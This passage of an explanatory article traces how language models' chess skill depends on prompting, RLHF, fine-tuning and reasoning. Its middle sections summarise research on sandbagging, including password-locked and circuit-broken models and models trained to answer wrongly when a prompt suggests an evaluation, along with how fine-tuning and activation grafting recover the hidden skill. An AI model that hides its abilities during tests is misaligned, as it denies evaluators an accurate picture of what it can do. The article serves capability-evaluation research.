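- OpenAI trained gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on more chess games.
- Some transformer architectures suit chess better than others. (The transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current language models.)
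- Different kinds of training data compete, so a model may learn chess well only if chess makes up a large enough share of what it reads.

If instruction tuning were the main cause, base models from other developers should have played much better than the chat models made from them. The gap in those families was much smaller than the gap between OpenAI's models, which counts against that explanation. However, a commenter who replied to Rauno noticed a flaw in the test. Base models continue text, so a fair test would have given them an unfinished game record, but Dynomight gave them instructions. Their poor results may therefore reflect the same problem the chat models had, a prompt that didn't suit them.

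The explanations based on the number of games and on competition between data are hard to tell apart from outside OpenAI. Under both, a model that has read more chess should play better. Only under the competition explanation would adding a lot of other text to the same chess games make the model play worse. Testing this would require training several models on different mixtures of data, and only OpenAI can do that with its own data.

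### Three examples and a repeated game

Dynomight soon published a follow-up in which GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI chat model, came close to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Willison (2024) reports in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now* that the two most helpful prompt changes were including three worked examples, each with an input and the expected move, and having the model write out the entire game so far before giving its next move.

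The examples probably worked the way labeled film reviews did for the small GPT-3 models in OpenAI's tests, by showing the model what kind of answer the task required. Three moves from other positions are too few to teach chess, so the model must already have had most of its playing strength.

Repeating the game may have helped in two ways. Willison describes it as a way for the model to reconstruct the state of the board, since each repeated move gives the network another chance to process the position. It also lets the model's next move continue an unbroken list of moves, as in a PGN file, instead of coming right after a user's message, as it would in a normal chat. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct had always played under nearly the same conditions.

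Neither change gives the model information about which move is good. By that rough test, the improvement mostly reveals ability the model already had, with some help from the extra text GPT-4o was allowed to write.

Dynomight found that listing the legal moves made play worse, although the list adds information. This fits better with the idea that the model plays by continuing a familiar kind of text than with the idea that its main difficulty is knowing what the rules allow. Published games don't include lists of legal moves, and most legal moves are bad ones that a strong player would never consider. Putting thirty of them in the prompt may make the model slightly more likely to play each one. The effect varied by model in *LLM CHESS*, where removing the list raised o4-mini's score but lowered Grok 3 Mini's, so a model with a weak grasp of the position may still need it.

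### The case against RLHF as the culprit

Slatton assumed that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct had not been trained on human feedback. However, Hackaday reported that OpenAI described it as an "InstructGPT 3.5 class model", and InstructGPT was trained with RLHF. The label doesn't show how much human-feedback training this model received, but if its training was similar to InstructGPT's, then a model can have such training and still play chess at 1750 Elo.

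As far as outsiders could see, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct differed from ChatGPT's models in that it accepted plain text and they accepted only messages. Hackaday attributed its good chess to tuning that made it better at following instructions. That can't be the reason, since ChatGPT's models had also learned to follow instructions and played worse.

The follow-up with GPT-4o is better evidence, because it changed only the prompt and not the weights. If post-training had erased GPT-4o's chess ability, no prompt could have brought it back. Post-training could still have removed part of that ability. GPT-4o was a newer model, and its base version might have played much better than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, so matching the older model wouldn't show that all the skill had survived. Slatton's thread contains a hint about how strong an OpenAI base model could be. Boris Power, who worked at OpenAI, had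 said that the rating was "around 1800", and Slatton took this to mean GPT-4. Nobody outside OpenAI could check, but if Power was describing the base version, it played about as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and far better than the chat version did in Acher's tests.

The chess skill came from the training data. Willison quotes an appendix to OpenAI's December 2023 paper on weak-to-strong generalization, according to which GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games in PGN format, and "only games with players of Elo 1800 or higher were included". A model trained to predict the moves in those games learns to imitate fairly strong players. In November 2024 Willison knew of no model from another developer with any talent for chess, which is consistent with OpenAI having done something unusual with its data.

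The appendix is about GPT-4, so applying its explanation to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct is an inference, though a reasonable one. In 2023, before the paper came out, a user in Slatton's thread suggested a less flattering explanation that was also based on data: someone had added a chess test to OpenAI's public collection of evaluations six months earlier, and OpenAI might have trained with it in mind.

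Data alone can't explain the whole pattern, because GPT-4 had the chess games in its training data and still played badly as a chat model. Data seems to explain the difference between OpenAI's models and those of other developers, while format seems to explain most of the difference among OpenAI's own models. That leaves little for architecture to explain. GPT-4o and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct reached similar strength once both had suitable prompts, and no public evidence suggests that they share a special design.

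### What human feedback rewards in a chess game

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in an online discussion against the idea that RLHF should improve a model's chess by teaching it to give users the strong opponent they want. RLHF rewards outputs that raters approve of and penalizes drift from the earlier model, but its objective does not include winning. Raters might mark down illegal moves, or prefer moves that look good but are still simple enough for them to follow. They probably saw few games, since chess is hardly an important product for an AI company.

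The formula for the ideal result of RLHF makes the argument more precise. For two possible replies a and b to the same prompt x, it gives

$$\frac{\pi^{*}(a\mid x)}{\pi^{*}(b\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b\mid x)}\;\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_\theta(x,a)-r_\theta(x,b)}{\beta}\Big)$$

If the reward model gives two moves the same score, the exponential equals 1 and the odds between them don't change. If it also scores a friendly paragraph above a bare move such as "Nf3", all bare moves become less likely, but their order stays the same. The trained model then chats about the game when it should be moving, but plays as well as before once a prompt gets it to write only a move. Acher's first attempts to prompt the chat models looked much like the first behavior, and GPT-4o's recovery looked like the second.

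The formula also shows how RLHF could make a model worse at chess. A reward model that can't judge chess moves will still give two moves slightly different scores, by accident. At β = 0.02, the value OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a difference of 0.05 multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-scoring move by e^2.5, or about 12, which could easily make a blunder more likely than a good move. This would happen directly only on prompts included in the training, and Gwern's point about how few chess games raters saw suggests that it was rare. Training on other prompts could still affect how the model plays chess.

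### Weak opponents and weak play

A model that imitates game records has no goal of winning, so it can play badly when its opponent does. Carlini tried the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White brings out the king on the second move. The best reply is to play normally, but the model brought out its own king, presumably because people who answer the Bongcloud in real games are often joking too. A commenter on the 2023 LessWrong post played White on a website that used the same model and kept moving the king up the board. The model copied each step, and White gave checkmate on move 9.

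Gwern suggested that something similar could distort tests against opponents that move at random. He was responding to a report that most models drew most of these games, which seemed too poor a result for models trained on so much chess. Random moves make the record look like a game between beginners, so a model that predicts the next move may predict a beginner's move and play worse than it can.

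An experiment by Carlini gives the conjecture some support. He took chess puzzles from real games and used a program to find a different sequence of legal moves that reached the same position through absurd play, such as giving away a queen for no reason. The right answer was the same, but the model solved only about half as many puzzles after the absurd sequence. Carlini suggested that the model may have predicted weak moves because the earlier play looked weak, or that the strange moves may have disrupted its internal representation of the board.

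Acher's games bear on both explanations. He began 73 games with ten random moves before handing the position to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which made an illegal move in only two of them. It evidently still tracked where most of the pieces were, so confusion about the board is somewhat less likely, though finding a legal move is much easier than solving a puzzle. He also played it against an engine that moved at random throughout, and in the 45 games without an illegal move, it won 44 and drew one. Random opposition therefore didn't reduce this model to random play. But a mediocre player also beats a random one nearly every time, so a fall in rating from 1750 to 1200 would hardly have shown in the results.

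Another participant in the discussion with Gwern doubted that the training data would teach a model to play badly against a random opponent. He argued that in existing records, such as one he found on Reddit, the competent player easily beats the random one, so a good imitator should do the same. Gwern replied that he wasn't sure he had ever seen a record of random play. If OpenAI's filter limited the chess collection to players rated 1800 or higher, the model would also have had to learn weak play from games elsewhere on the web.

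Changing the players' ratings in the PGN header would test the conjecture without altering the position on the board. Acher tried two headers, and the model's rating barely changed, from 1742 with the first to 1752 with the second, but both headers listed players rated above 2600. Neither Acher nor Carlini reported a test with beginners' ratings in the header.

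## Fine-tuning as a test of hidden skill

Dynomight got GPT-4o to play chess well by changing only the prompt. Fine-tuning changes the weights too, so evaluators often treat it as a more thorough search for what a model can do. If a model still fails at a task after training on good examples, they take the failure as evidence that it lacks the skill. This inference is safe only if fine-tuning brings out the best a model can do, and an experiment with gpt-3.5-turbo suggested that it may not.

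### The same chess game in two formats

*When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities* (2024), a post first published as *Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation*, describes an experiment using about 6,800 chess games, most of them between humans on Lichess. The experimenters stopped each game at a random point and asked gpt-3.5-turbo, the chat model, for the next move. Some prompts gave the game so far as one block of moves, and others gave it as a conversation with one move per message.

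The main measure was the illegal-move rate, which ranged from about 5% to just over 25% among the prompts that nearly always produced output formatted as a chess move. The completion model gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, given an unfinished PGN record, made illegal moves 0.1% of the time as White and 0.25% as Black. If errors were independent, a model with a 5% rate would get through 40 moves without an illegal one about 13% of the time, compared with about 90% for a model with a 0.25% rate.

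Small changes to the prompt had effects that were hard to predict. Removing a request to play at 2000 Elo made little difference, while repeating the task after the list of moves helped a great deal. Adding three sample outputs hurt performance a lot, although worked examples later helped GPT-4o. The three samples were bare moves with no game attached, and one of them, "aRxd3#", was incorrect because chess notation puts the piece first.

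The experimenters also measured move quality, using Stockfish 16 to estimate how much worse the position became after the model's move than after Stockfish's own choice. They could not distinguish the best chat prompts from the completion model. But they could only compare positions in which every setup had found a legal move, which excluded many of the positions where the models were most likely to make mistakes. The result suggests that the chat model chose good moves when it tracked the board accurately, but it doesn't show that the two models were equally strong.

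The experimenters then fine-tuned models separately for each prompt using best-of-N, in which a model proposes several answers and trains on the best of them. This largely removed the differences caused by prompt wording, and the five models trained on whole games chose very similar moves. The difference between formats remained. The fine-tuned models fell into two clear groups by illegal-move rate, with the one-move-per-message models worse, and there was a similar but weaker split in move quality. No fine-tuned chat model played legally as consistently as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The post concluded that a fine-tuned score is very weak evidence of the best score that many other people, each trying their own prompts, could get from the same model.

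Commenters thought this went too far. Fabien Roger, who had run fine-tuning experiments on deliberately hidden skills, asked how many examples the experimenters had used, how large N was, and whether they had tried other learning rates or repeated any run. In his own work, fine-tuning was much too weak with the wrong learning rate or too few passes through the data. He also suspected that OpenAI's fine-tuning service trained only a very small set of added weights. GPT-3.5 had probably trained on a huge amount of chess in one notation, so its trouble with another layout might be specific to chess. He proposed the narrower title that the post now has. Another commenter added that small changes in a fine-tuning setup often matter a lot, whatever the prompt looks like.

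As these objections show, one model, one game and one light training method can't establish the general conclusion, but the results do support a narrower one. Someone who had fine-tuned gpt-3.5-turbo this way on the message format alone would have underestimated what the same weights could do with the same kind of training and a different layout. More data might have closed the gap, but a tester who didn't know about it would have had no reason to collect more. Dynomight also tried fine-tuning, though Willison found those results less convincing than the ones from better prompts.

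### Skills hidden behind a password

Nobody knew how well gpt-3.5-turbo could play chess at its best, so nobody could tell how much skill the fine-tuning had missed. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by training models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The score with the password was the known target, and they tried to reach it by fine-tuning the models without the password.

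Under their definition of a hidden skill, a model has the skill if some "reasonable" prompt brings it out, meaning one that doesn't itself supply the skill. For translating French words, telling the model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary is not.

Fine-tuning usually recovered the hidden skill with very few demonstrations. For programming problems and competition mathematics, Greenblatt and colleagues used GPT-4's demonstrations to fine-tune 7-billion-parameter models that imitated a 1-billion-parameter model. A single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 were not much better than four. MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, took a few hundred. The researchers suggest this is because a full written solution gives the model more information than a single-letter answer and is harder to memorize.

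Fine-tuning on one subject or difficulty level also usually unlocked the others, even when each had its own password. But fine-tuning on a subject that had never been locked did little to unlock the locked ones.

Training on demonstrations failed to restore the locked models' full performance when the demonstrations were poor or the model could not imitate them well. Models trained on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their scores with the password, no matter how many examples they were trained on. On a task that asked for explanations of bugs in code, even good reference answers left a large gap. The gap closed when the answers came from the strong model that the locked model had learned to copy, so the obstacle was probably the style of the reference answers.

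Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, for cases where evaluators can recognize a good answer but cannot write one. In one version, they had the model answer 640 problems, trained it on 64 of the best answers, and ran this cycle 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden skill in programming and bug-finding when the weak behavior was good enough to produce some right answers. In mathematics, the model imitated one so weak that there were few right answers to reward.

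The chess experiment used a similar method, best-of-N fine-tuning, which can only reinforce moves that the model itself proposes. Roger asked whether training on known good moves would have worked better. If so, the gap between formats arose partly because the fine-tuning didn't find good moves to reinforce.

### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning

*The Elicitation Game*, which Hofstätter and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, compared fine-tuning with methods that take fewer resources. One was prompting, including worked examples and "prefilling", where the tester writes the first words of the model's answer. Another was activation steering, which changes the numbers that pass between a network's layers while it runs. The team tested ordinary password-locked models and a tougher kind called circuit-broken, in which training had also changed the model's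 internal processing whenever the password was missing.

On multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, prompting recovered the hidden skill in both kinds of model, and steering failed. Programming skill was harder to recover, perhaps because a program has to be correct from start to finish, while a multiple-choice answer needs only one correct letter. Only fine-tuning recovered it in the circuit-broken models, and it worked even when it simply trained them not to refuse requests. Combining methods generally helped, and Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning wherever an evaluator can do it.

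Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, repeated the comparison on eleven password-locked models of between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. They measured the share of the gap that each method closed:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{score after elicitation}-\text{locked score}}{\text{score with password}-\text{locked score}}$$

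Fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103% of performance on a multiple-choice science test, where 100% means a model did as well as it had with the password. This strongly supports the earlier results for this kind of lock. A new form of steering did equally well. The table gives average recovery for five of the eleven models.

| Model | Fine-tuning | Grafting | Setting the coordinate to zero | Adding noise to the weights |
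|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 102% | 98% | 34% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% | 94% | 6% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 92% | 96% | 68% | 1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 90% | 98% | 25% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 100% | 101% | 0% |

Grafting begins with the model's activations, the numbers inside the network, written as a vector h. The researchers recorded h when the model answered honestly and when it held back, and took the direction v from one average to the other. Ordinary steering adds some amount of v. Grafting removes whatever amount of v is present and replaces it with t*, the amount found in honest answers:

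$$h \;\mapsto\; h-(h^{\top}v)\,v+t^{*}v$$

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the coordinate along v was about −28 when the model was locked and +68 when it was unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the coordinate had moved about 61% of the way from the locked value to the unlocked one, to roughly +31, and then rose steeply. Setting the coordinate to zero covers only 29% of the distance, so it usually fails to unlock this model. A tester who tried only a small shift might easily conclude that steering doesn't work or that the model had no hidden skill.

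The comparison gives grafting an unfair advantage, because its honest reference came from running the model with the password. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) points out that an evaluator who knows the password doesn't need to elicit anything, and uses prefilled answers instead. Prefilling recovers part of the hidden skill without any training. When Le and colleagues took their own reference without the password, recovery fell to about 28%. Fine-tuning needs no such reference, but it does need good answers to train on.

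Their results on circuit breaking contradict *The Elicitation Game*. In a circuit-broken model they built themselves, even fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the gap. The model still had the skill, since its accuracy with the password was within 4 percentage points of the original model's. Differences between the two teams' models and fine-tuning runs may explain the disagreement.

The measured recovery also depends on the scoring rule. Le and colleagues tested grafting on a circuit-broken model that Hofstätter and colleagues had released. Grafting seemed to recover 89% of the gap when they looked only at which answer letter the model favored. When they let the model write freely, much of the text was incoherent, and recovery fell to 35%.

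### One demonstration, and a false alarm

Evaluators of a real model don't know whether it is sandbagging, which means concealing an ability during a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the UK's AI Security Institute, gave one team a mixture of locked and harmless models and asked it to find the locked ones. The models were larger than most in the earlier studies, and the locked ones were built on Llama 3.3 70B.

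Prompting was unreliable, but fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of the test task restored the full performance of every locked model. Training against refusals failed, although it had succeeded in *The Elicitation Game*. Training on demonstrations from tests where the model was not holding back also failed, which agrees with what Greenblatt and colleagues found when they trained on subjects the lock didn't cover. Demonstrations therefore probably need to come from the task on which the model is suspected of holding back.

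Some of the harmless models also improved after fine-tuning, so a jump in score doesn't prove that a model was hiding skill. The model may have been using the wrong answer format before, or the training may have taught it something. With only ten models across two games, Taylor and colleagues could not estimate how often such false alarms would occur.

### Measuring how much the training supplied

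If a single example produces a large improvement, most of the skill must have been in the model beforehand. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turn this intuition into a measure. Before each training example, the model gives the correct answer some probability. The loss ℓ is the negative logarithm of that probability, so with logarithms to base 2, a model guessing among four answers has a loss of 2 bits. Excess description length, or EDL, adds up how much worse the model did on each new example than the finished model does on unseen ones:

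$$\text{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)-L_{\text{test}}(\theta^{*})\big]$$

Here θ_{i−1} stands for the weights just before the model trains on question x_i with answer y_i, θ* for the final weights, and L_test for the average loss on new questions.

Suppose two models both start by guessing among four answers, a loss of 2 bits per example, and both finish with an average loss of 0.2 bits. The first keeps guessing for five examples and then drops to its final loss, so its EDL is 5 × (2 − 0.2) = 9 bits. The second improves steadily over 5,000 examples, with an average loss of 1.1 bits during training, so its EDL is 5,000 × (1.1 − 0.2) = 4,500 bits. The two models have the same scores before and after training, but the second absorbed 500 times as much information from the data.

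*Bits That Count*, a companion paper, applied the measure to real models on tasks that included arithmetic, reading and science questions. Drawing out an existing skill took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level, and sometimes one example was enough. Controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

A low EDL can still be misleading if the model mostly had to learn how to format its answers. Formatting is easy to learn and can produce a quick early gain, so Donoway and colleagues advise scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer. In chess, for example, a tester would want to separate learning to reply with only a move from learning to choose a better move.

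Another way to estimate hidden skill is to limit how many parameters fine-tuning can change. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training a few thousand to tens of thousands recovered 95%. Such a small number of parameters can hardly store a new skill, though some of the gain may again come from learning the format.

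*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) proposes a similar test for a suspected hidden behavior. Testers train a small fraction of the model's parameters and divide the resulting score by the score after training all of them. Because some behaviors are easy for any model to learn, they then compare this ratio with the ratio for similar models that they believe don't have the behavior.

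### Deliberate hiding and ordinary post-training

The simple account of RLHF suggests that it mostly changes how likely a model is to give answers it could already produce. If so, a few demonstrations could also bring back a skill that ordinary post-training had made less likely to appear. The studies that trained very few parameters partly support this account, because this was enough to elicit skills that nobody had deliberately hidden.

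Password-locked models are probably easier to unlock than most models with naturally hidden skills. Greenblatt and colleagues had usually trained the strong behavior on the same task they tested, which made it easier to recover, and the lock could be a simple rule about whether the password was present. A skill that depends on context in more complicated ways may be harder to recover. They checked one part of this concern with small networks that learned to apply sequences of simple functions. Networks locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as networks locked afterwards, but the amount was still small.

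Le and colleagues compared models prompted to hold back with models fine-tuned to do so. The directions that separated honest from dishonest answers were almost perpendicular in the two cases, and grafting along the direction from the prompted case recovered about 0% in the fine-tuned case. If two deliberate methods of suppressing the same answers differ this much inside the network, the side effects of RLHF may well differ from both.

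They also used reinforcement learning, which is closer to how companies now post-train models, to train models to answer wrongly whenever the prompt suggested an evaluation. Grafting still recovered between 95% and 101% when the answer was a single letter. When the models wrote free-form answers, three of four usable training runs produced models that no graft could restore without damaging their fluency.

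Playing chess through separate messages may be a different problem from password-locking. A password-locked model can already do the task in the tester's format and needs only the password. gpt-3.5-turbo may never have learned to track the board through a conversation, even if it could do so through an ordinary game record. Fine-tuning would then have to connect the new format to the old skill, which could take far more than one example.

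### Fine-tuning as an upper bound

People who call a fine-tuned score an upper bound usually mean only that it estimates the most users will get from the model through prompts alone. As one commenter on the chess post put it, trying very hard at fine-tuning probably draws out more ability than trying very hard at prompting. If so, an evaluator who fine-tunes the model well can make this estimate. Results on ordinary password-locked models support this when good demonstrations are available.

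The circuit-broken model that Le and colleagues built is a counterexample. A prompt containing the password brought out nearly all of its skill, while fine-tuning brought out less than a fifth. The model was artificial, and more training might have worked, but an evaluator with only the fine-tuned score would have greatly underestimated what a user with the password could do.

Poor demonstrations can cause a real evaluation to underestimate a model's abilities. Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous weapons and hacking abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that their results with Llama 7B weaken the conclusions from such a test, since a stronger model trained on a weaker one's answers may still perform well below its best.

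A fine-tuned score can also overstate what users could get by prompting if training teaches the model something new, as it may have done with some of the harmless models in the sandbagging study. That extra ability is still relevant if users can fine-tune the model themselves, as are any gains from tools, a better harness and much larger training runs. A short fine-tuning test does not measure those further gains.

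## Chess with reasoning models

The chat models of 2023 and 2024 had to choose a chess move almost at once, so they played best when the prompt looked like the game records they had learned from. Developers train reasoning models, largely by reinforcement learning, to write out a long stretch of working before they answer. In chess, such a model can note where the pieces stand, try out a move and look for the reply. Kolasani and colleagues tested both kinds of model in *LLM CHESS* and found a large gap between them.

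### Thirty games against a random player

The model played Black against an opponent that picked legal moves at random. On each turn, the harness started a new conversation with no record of earlier moves, and the model chose among its three actions. The game was a draw if neither side had won after 100 moves each. The table shows averages over the 44 models that scored any points.

| Result | 15 reasoning models | 29 other models |
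|---|---|---|
| Won by checkmate | 45.4% | 0.7% |
| Drew | 30.2% | 24.6% |
| Lost by checkmate | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| Forfeited by breaking the protocol | 24.4% | 71.9% |

These averages overstate both groups' performance because they exclude another 35 models that forfeited every game. Those models included four versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and the reasoning model QwQ-32B, even though QwQ-32B wrote about 8,000 tokens per move. At the other extreme, OpenAI's o3 at medium reasoning effort won all 30 of its games.

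GPT-4 followed the *LLM CHESS* protocol perfectly but won no games. The published percentages imply that, of its 33 games, it lost three by checkmate and reached the move limit in the other 30. Its rating in Acher's 2023 tests was about 1300, easily enough to beat an opponent that moves at random. Part of the difference is probably that GPT-4 could see the earlier moves in Acher's tests but not in *LLM CHESS*. Facing random moves may also have led GPT-4 to play worse.

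Most of the reasoning models differ from the non-reasoning models in their weights as well as in how much they write. Claude 3.7 Sonnet allows a cleaner comparison because users can turn its extended reasoning on or off. With reasoning on, it won 9 of 37 games and forfeited none. With reasoning off, it won 2 of 42, lost 5 by checkmate and forfeited 5. At least some of the benefit therefore seems to come from writing out the reasoning.

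The reasoning models also chose better moves. Kolasani and colleagues counted a move as a blunder if it cut the player's estimated chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points. GPT-4.1 mini, which has no reasoning training, blundered on 31% of its turns. The reasoning model o4-mini blundered on 11% at low effort and 4% at medium.

### How a forfeit becomes a chess loss

A model that keeps breaking the protocol forfeits the game, which the harness records as a loss. A draw counts as half a win. DeepSeek-R1 won 7 games, drew 5 and forfeited 18, for a score of 31.7%. GPT-4o won one game, drew 27 and lost two by checkmate, for a score of 48.3%. GPT-4o therefore ranks higher, although R1 won more games and was never checkmated. R1 scored 79% in the 12 games it finished, but this slightly overstates how well it plays, because a model that wins quickly has fewer turns in which to forfeit.

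Most of the errors were replies that the harness could not read as one of the three actions, rather than mistakes about chess. Across 76 models, it received about 123 such replies per 1,000 moves, compared with 75 attempts at illegal moves. The rule still makes sense for someone who wants a model to operate software, where an unreadable command is a real failure.

Kolasani and colleagues recovered many of the lost points by combining models. They had R1 and two copies of GPT-4.1 mini each propose a reply, and another model from the GPT-4.1 family write the final one. This combination scored 62.9%, compared with 32.3% for R1 alone. The same arrangement with Gemini 2.5 Pro raised its score from 41.9% to 78.9%, and no game in either test ended in a forfeit. GPT-4.1 scored 43.8% by itself, so the reasoning models probably supplied the good moves and the GPT-4.1 models probably put them into a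 form the harness accepted.

### A rating from a chess engine

Beating an opponent that moves at random is little evidence of strength, so the strongest models also played Dragon 1, a chess engine with adjustable skill. Its lowest level has an estimated rating of 250 on chess.com's scale, and each further level adds 125. At low reasoning effort, o3 earned a rating of about 758, above the chess.com user average of 611. No other model tested against the engine reached that average.

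o3's rating of 758 should predict its results against each level. The rating includes 35 points to compensate for o3 always playing Black, so the predictions below use 723.

| Dragon's estimated rating | 250 | 375 | 500 | 625 | 750 | 1375 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3's score | 82% | 73% | 76% | 68% | 72% | 3% |
| Score predicted by the Elo formula | 94% | 88% | 78% | 64% | 46% | 2% |

The single rating predicts o3's total score correctly, but not how that score is spread across Dragon's levels. o3 did nearly as well against the fifth level as against the second. Dragon's weak levels may be closer in strength than their ratings suggest, or o3 may have lost some games through its own mistakes, however its opponent played.

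o3 soon had stronger successors. In September 2025, Saplin, in *Can LLMs Play Chess?*, reported that newer models such as GPT-5 could play reasonable chess and beat an average chess.com player.

### Changing the board, the tools and the history

Kolasani and colleagues changed the harness for two reasoning models at low effort and replayed 30 games against the random mover. The table gives the scores in percent.

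| Harness | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.7 | 73.3 |
| Board always in the prompt | 66.7 | 83.3 |
| Legal moves always in the prompt | 68.3 | 93.3 |
| Both in the prompt, moving the only action | 71.7 | 96.7 |
| Board drawn in plain letters | 63.3 | 88.3 |
| Board as FEN | 63.3 | 95.0 |
| Model plays White | 78.3 | 83.3 |
| Board as FEN, no list of legal moves | 36.7 | 86.7 |
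| Past moves added | 75.0 | 76.7 |
| Past moves added, moving the only action | 66.7 | 95.0 |

When the board was given in FEN both with and without the list of legal moves, removing the list was followed by a fall from 95.0% to 86.7% for o4-mini and from 63.3% to 36.7% for Grok 3 Mini. With only 30 games per setting, chance could explain o4-mini's 8-point fall, but hardly Grok 3 Mini's 27-point one. The paper's main text attributes a 13-point gain for o4-mini to removing the list, but it compares that run with the standard harness, which shows the board as a diagram. The run without the list used FEN because the diagram doesn't show whether a player may still castle, and an appendix names the FEN row as the proper baseline. The apparent gain came from the board format, so o4-mini's result does not support Dynomight's finding that a list of legal moves makes play worse.

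The harness in which o4-mini could only make moves gave it no information that it couldn't have fetched with tools in the standard harness. Having to choose and call those tools had therefore evidently made the model look less skilled at chess than it was. Adding the past moves to the simpler harness made no clear difference (95.0% with them, 96.7% without).

In the standard harness, giving o4-mini the past moves cut its blunder rate from 11.2% to 1.6% but raised its score by only 3 points. The score may not reflect better play because a model that avoids blunders against a random mover still gets only half a point if it can't force checkmate before the move limit.

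### More reasoning and more samples

Longer reasoning consistently improved results. Over all its games against the random mover, o4-mini scored 71% at low effort, 84% at medium and 96% at high, writing about 700, 2,200 and 5,700 tokens per move. The cost rose from $0.53 to $2.71 per game. Against Dragon's lowest level, it scored 30%, 54% and 61% at the same three settings. The weights stayed the same and the extra tokens brought no outside information, so the gains came from skill that the model already had but did not use at lower effort.

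High effort also caused a new kind of failure. In 14 of 63 games against Dragon's two lowest levels, o4-mini did not reply within the harness's ten-minute limit. Four of six games still failed with a limit of an hour. Kolasani and colleagues say they scored such games as losses, but the game totals in their results appear to leave them out.

Parallel sampling helped much less. In one test, three copies of o4-mini at low effort proposed replies, and a copy at medium effort wrote the final one. This setup did slightly better against Dragon's lowest level than medium effort alone, while five proposers did slightly worse. The final copy had no outside check on which proposal was best, whereas Codex had its benchmark's tests.

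### Familiar and unfamiliar positions

A reasoning model could be working out its moves or using the extra text to recall similar positions it has seen. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) tried to separate the two with 1,500 positions, divided equally into familiar, intermediate and unfamiliar groups. Each familiar position had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. The intermediate positions came from ten random moves by each side and did not appear in the database. The researchers made the unfamiliar positions by scattering both kings and up to ten other pieces per side across the board. Every model received each position as FEN and had to give one move.

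The models made illegal moves much more often as the positions became less familiar. At its lowest reasoning setting, Gemini 3 Flash gave an illegal move in 0.2% of familiar positions, 8.2% of intermediate ones and 51.6% of unfamiliar ones. For Claude Opus 4.6 with its extended reasoning off, the figures were 2.2%, 17.0% and 72.0%. Because the rules are the same in every position, Pleiss and colleagues treat this as their best evidence that the models have not fully learned the rules.

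Some of the increase has other causes. The researchers counted unreadable answers as illegal moves, and these made up 14.4% of all Claude's answers and nearly half of its recorded illegal moves. Scattered pieces also probably leave kings in check and pieces pinned more often than in normal games, so a natural-looking move is more likely to break the rules. The researchers gave positions only in FEN, which GPT-3.5 had struggled with in 2023.

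They then compared GPT-5 at minimal and moderate reasoning effort. They scored each move by how much worse it left the position than the engine's choice, in hundredths of a pawn. The maximum loss was 1,000, which was also the penalty for an illegal move. With more reasoning, the average loss fell from about 51 to 12 in familiar positions and from about 846 to 299 in unfamiliar ones. GPT-5 used about 3,400 tokens on each familiar position and 17,000 on each unfamiliar one.

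Pleiss and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly amplifies memorization, because it reduced the loss by 22.5% per 1,000 tokens in familiar positions but only 3.8% in unfamiliar ones. This measure favors their conclusion because a loss can't fall by more than 100%. With the 17,000 tokens used in unfamiliar positions, even perfect play would have scored only 5.9% per 1,000 tokens. In absolute terms, reasoning reduced the loss by over ten times as much in the unfamiliar positions. The results do show that GPT-5 played far worse there even after much more reasoning, but those positions may also have been harder. Without human players for comparison, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from difficulty.

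### Training a small model to play

For *CHESSARENA* (2025, presented at ACL 2026), Liu, He and colleagues had 13 models play one another in more than 800 games. They rated the players with Glicko, a refinement of Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is. In "Bullet" games the model had to move without writing any reasoning, and in "Blitz" games it could reason first. When given a list of legal moves in both formats, GPT-4.1 rated 1583 in Bullet and 1686 in Blitz, and DeepSeek-V3 rated 1382 and 1553. Neither is a reasoning model, so a little written reasoning seems to help ordinary chat models too, although the uncertainty intervals overlap.

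In "Blindfold" games, the model saw only a conversation containing the moves so far. GPT-4.1's rating was 1699 in this mode, about the same as in Blitz. The one-move-per-message format that had hurt gpt-3.5-turbo apparently did not hurt this newer model, at least when it also had the legal moves.

The best model, o3, rated well below Maia-1100, an engine that imitates amateur human players. Several models rated below a player that chooses moves at random, mainly because they forfeited games.

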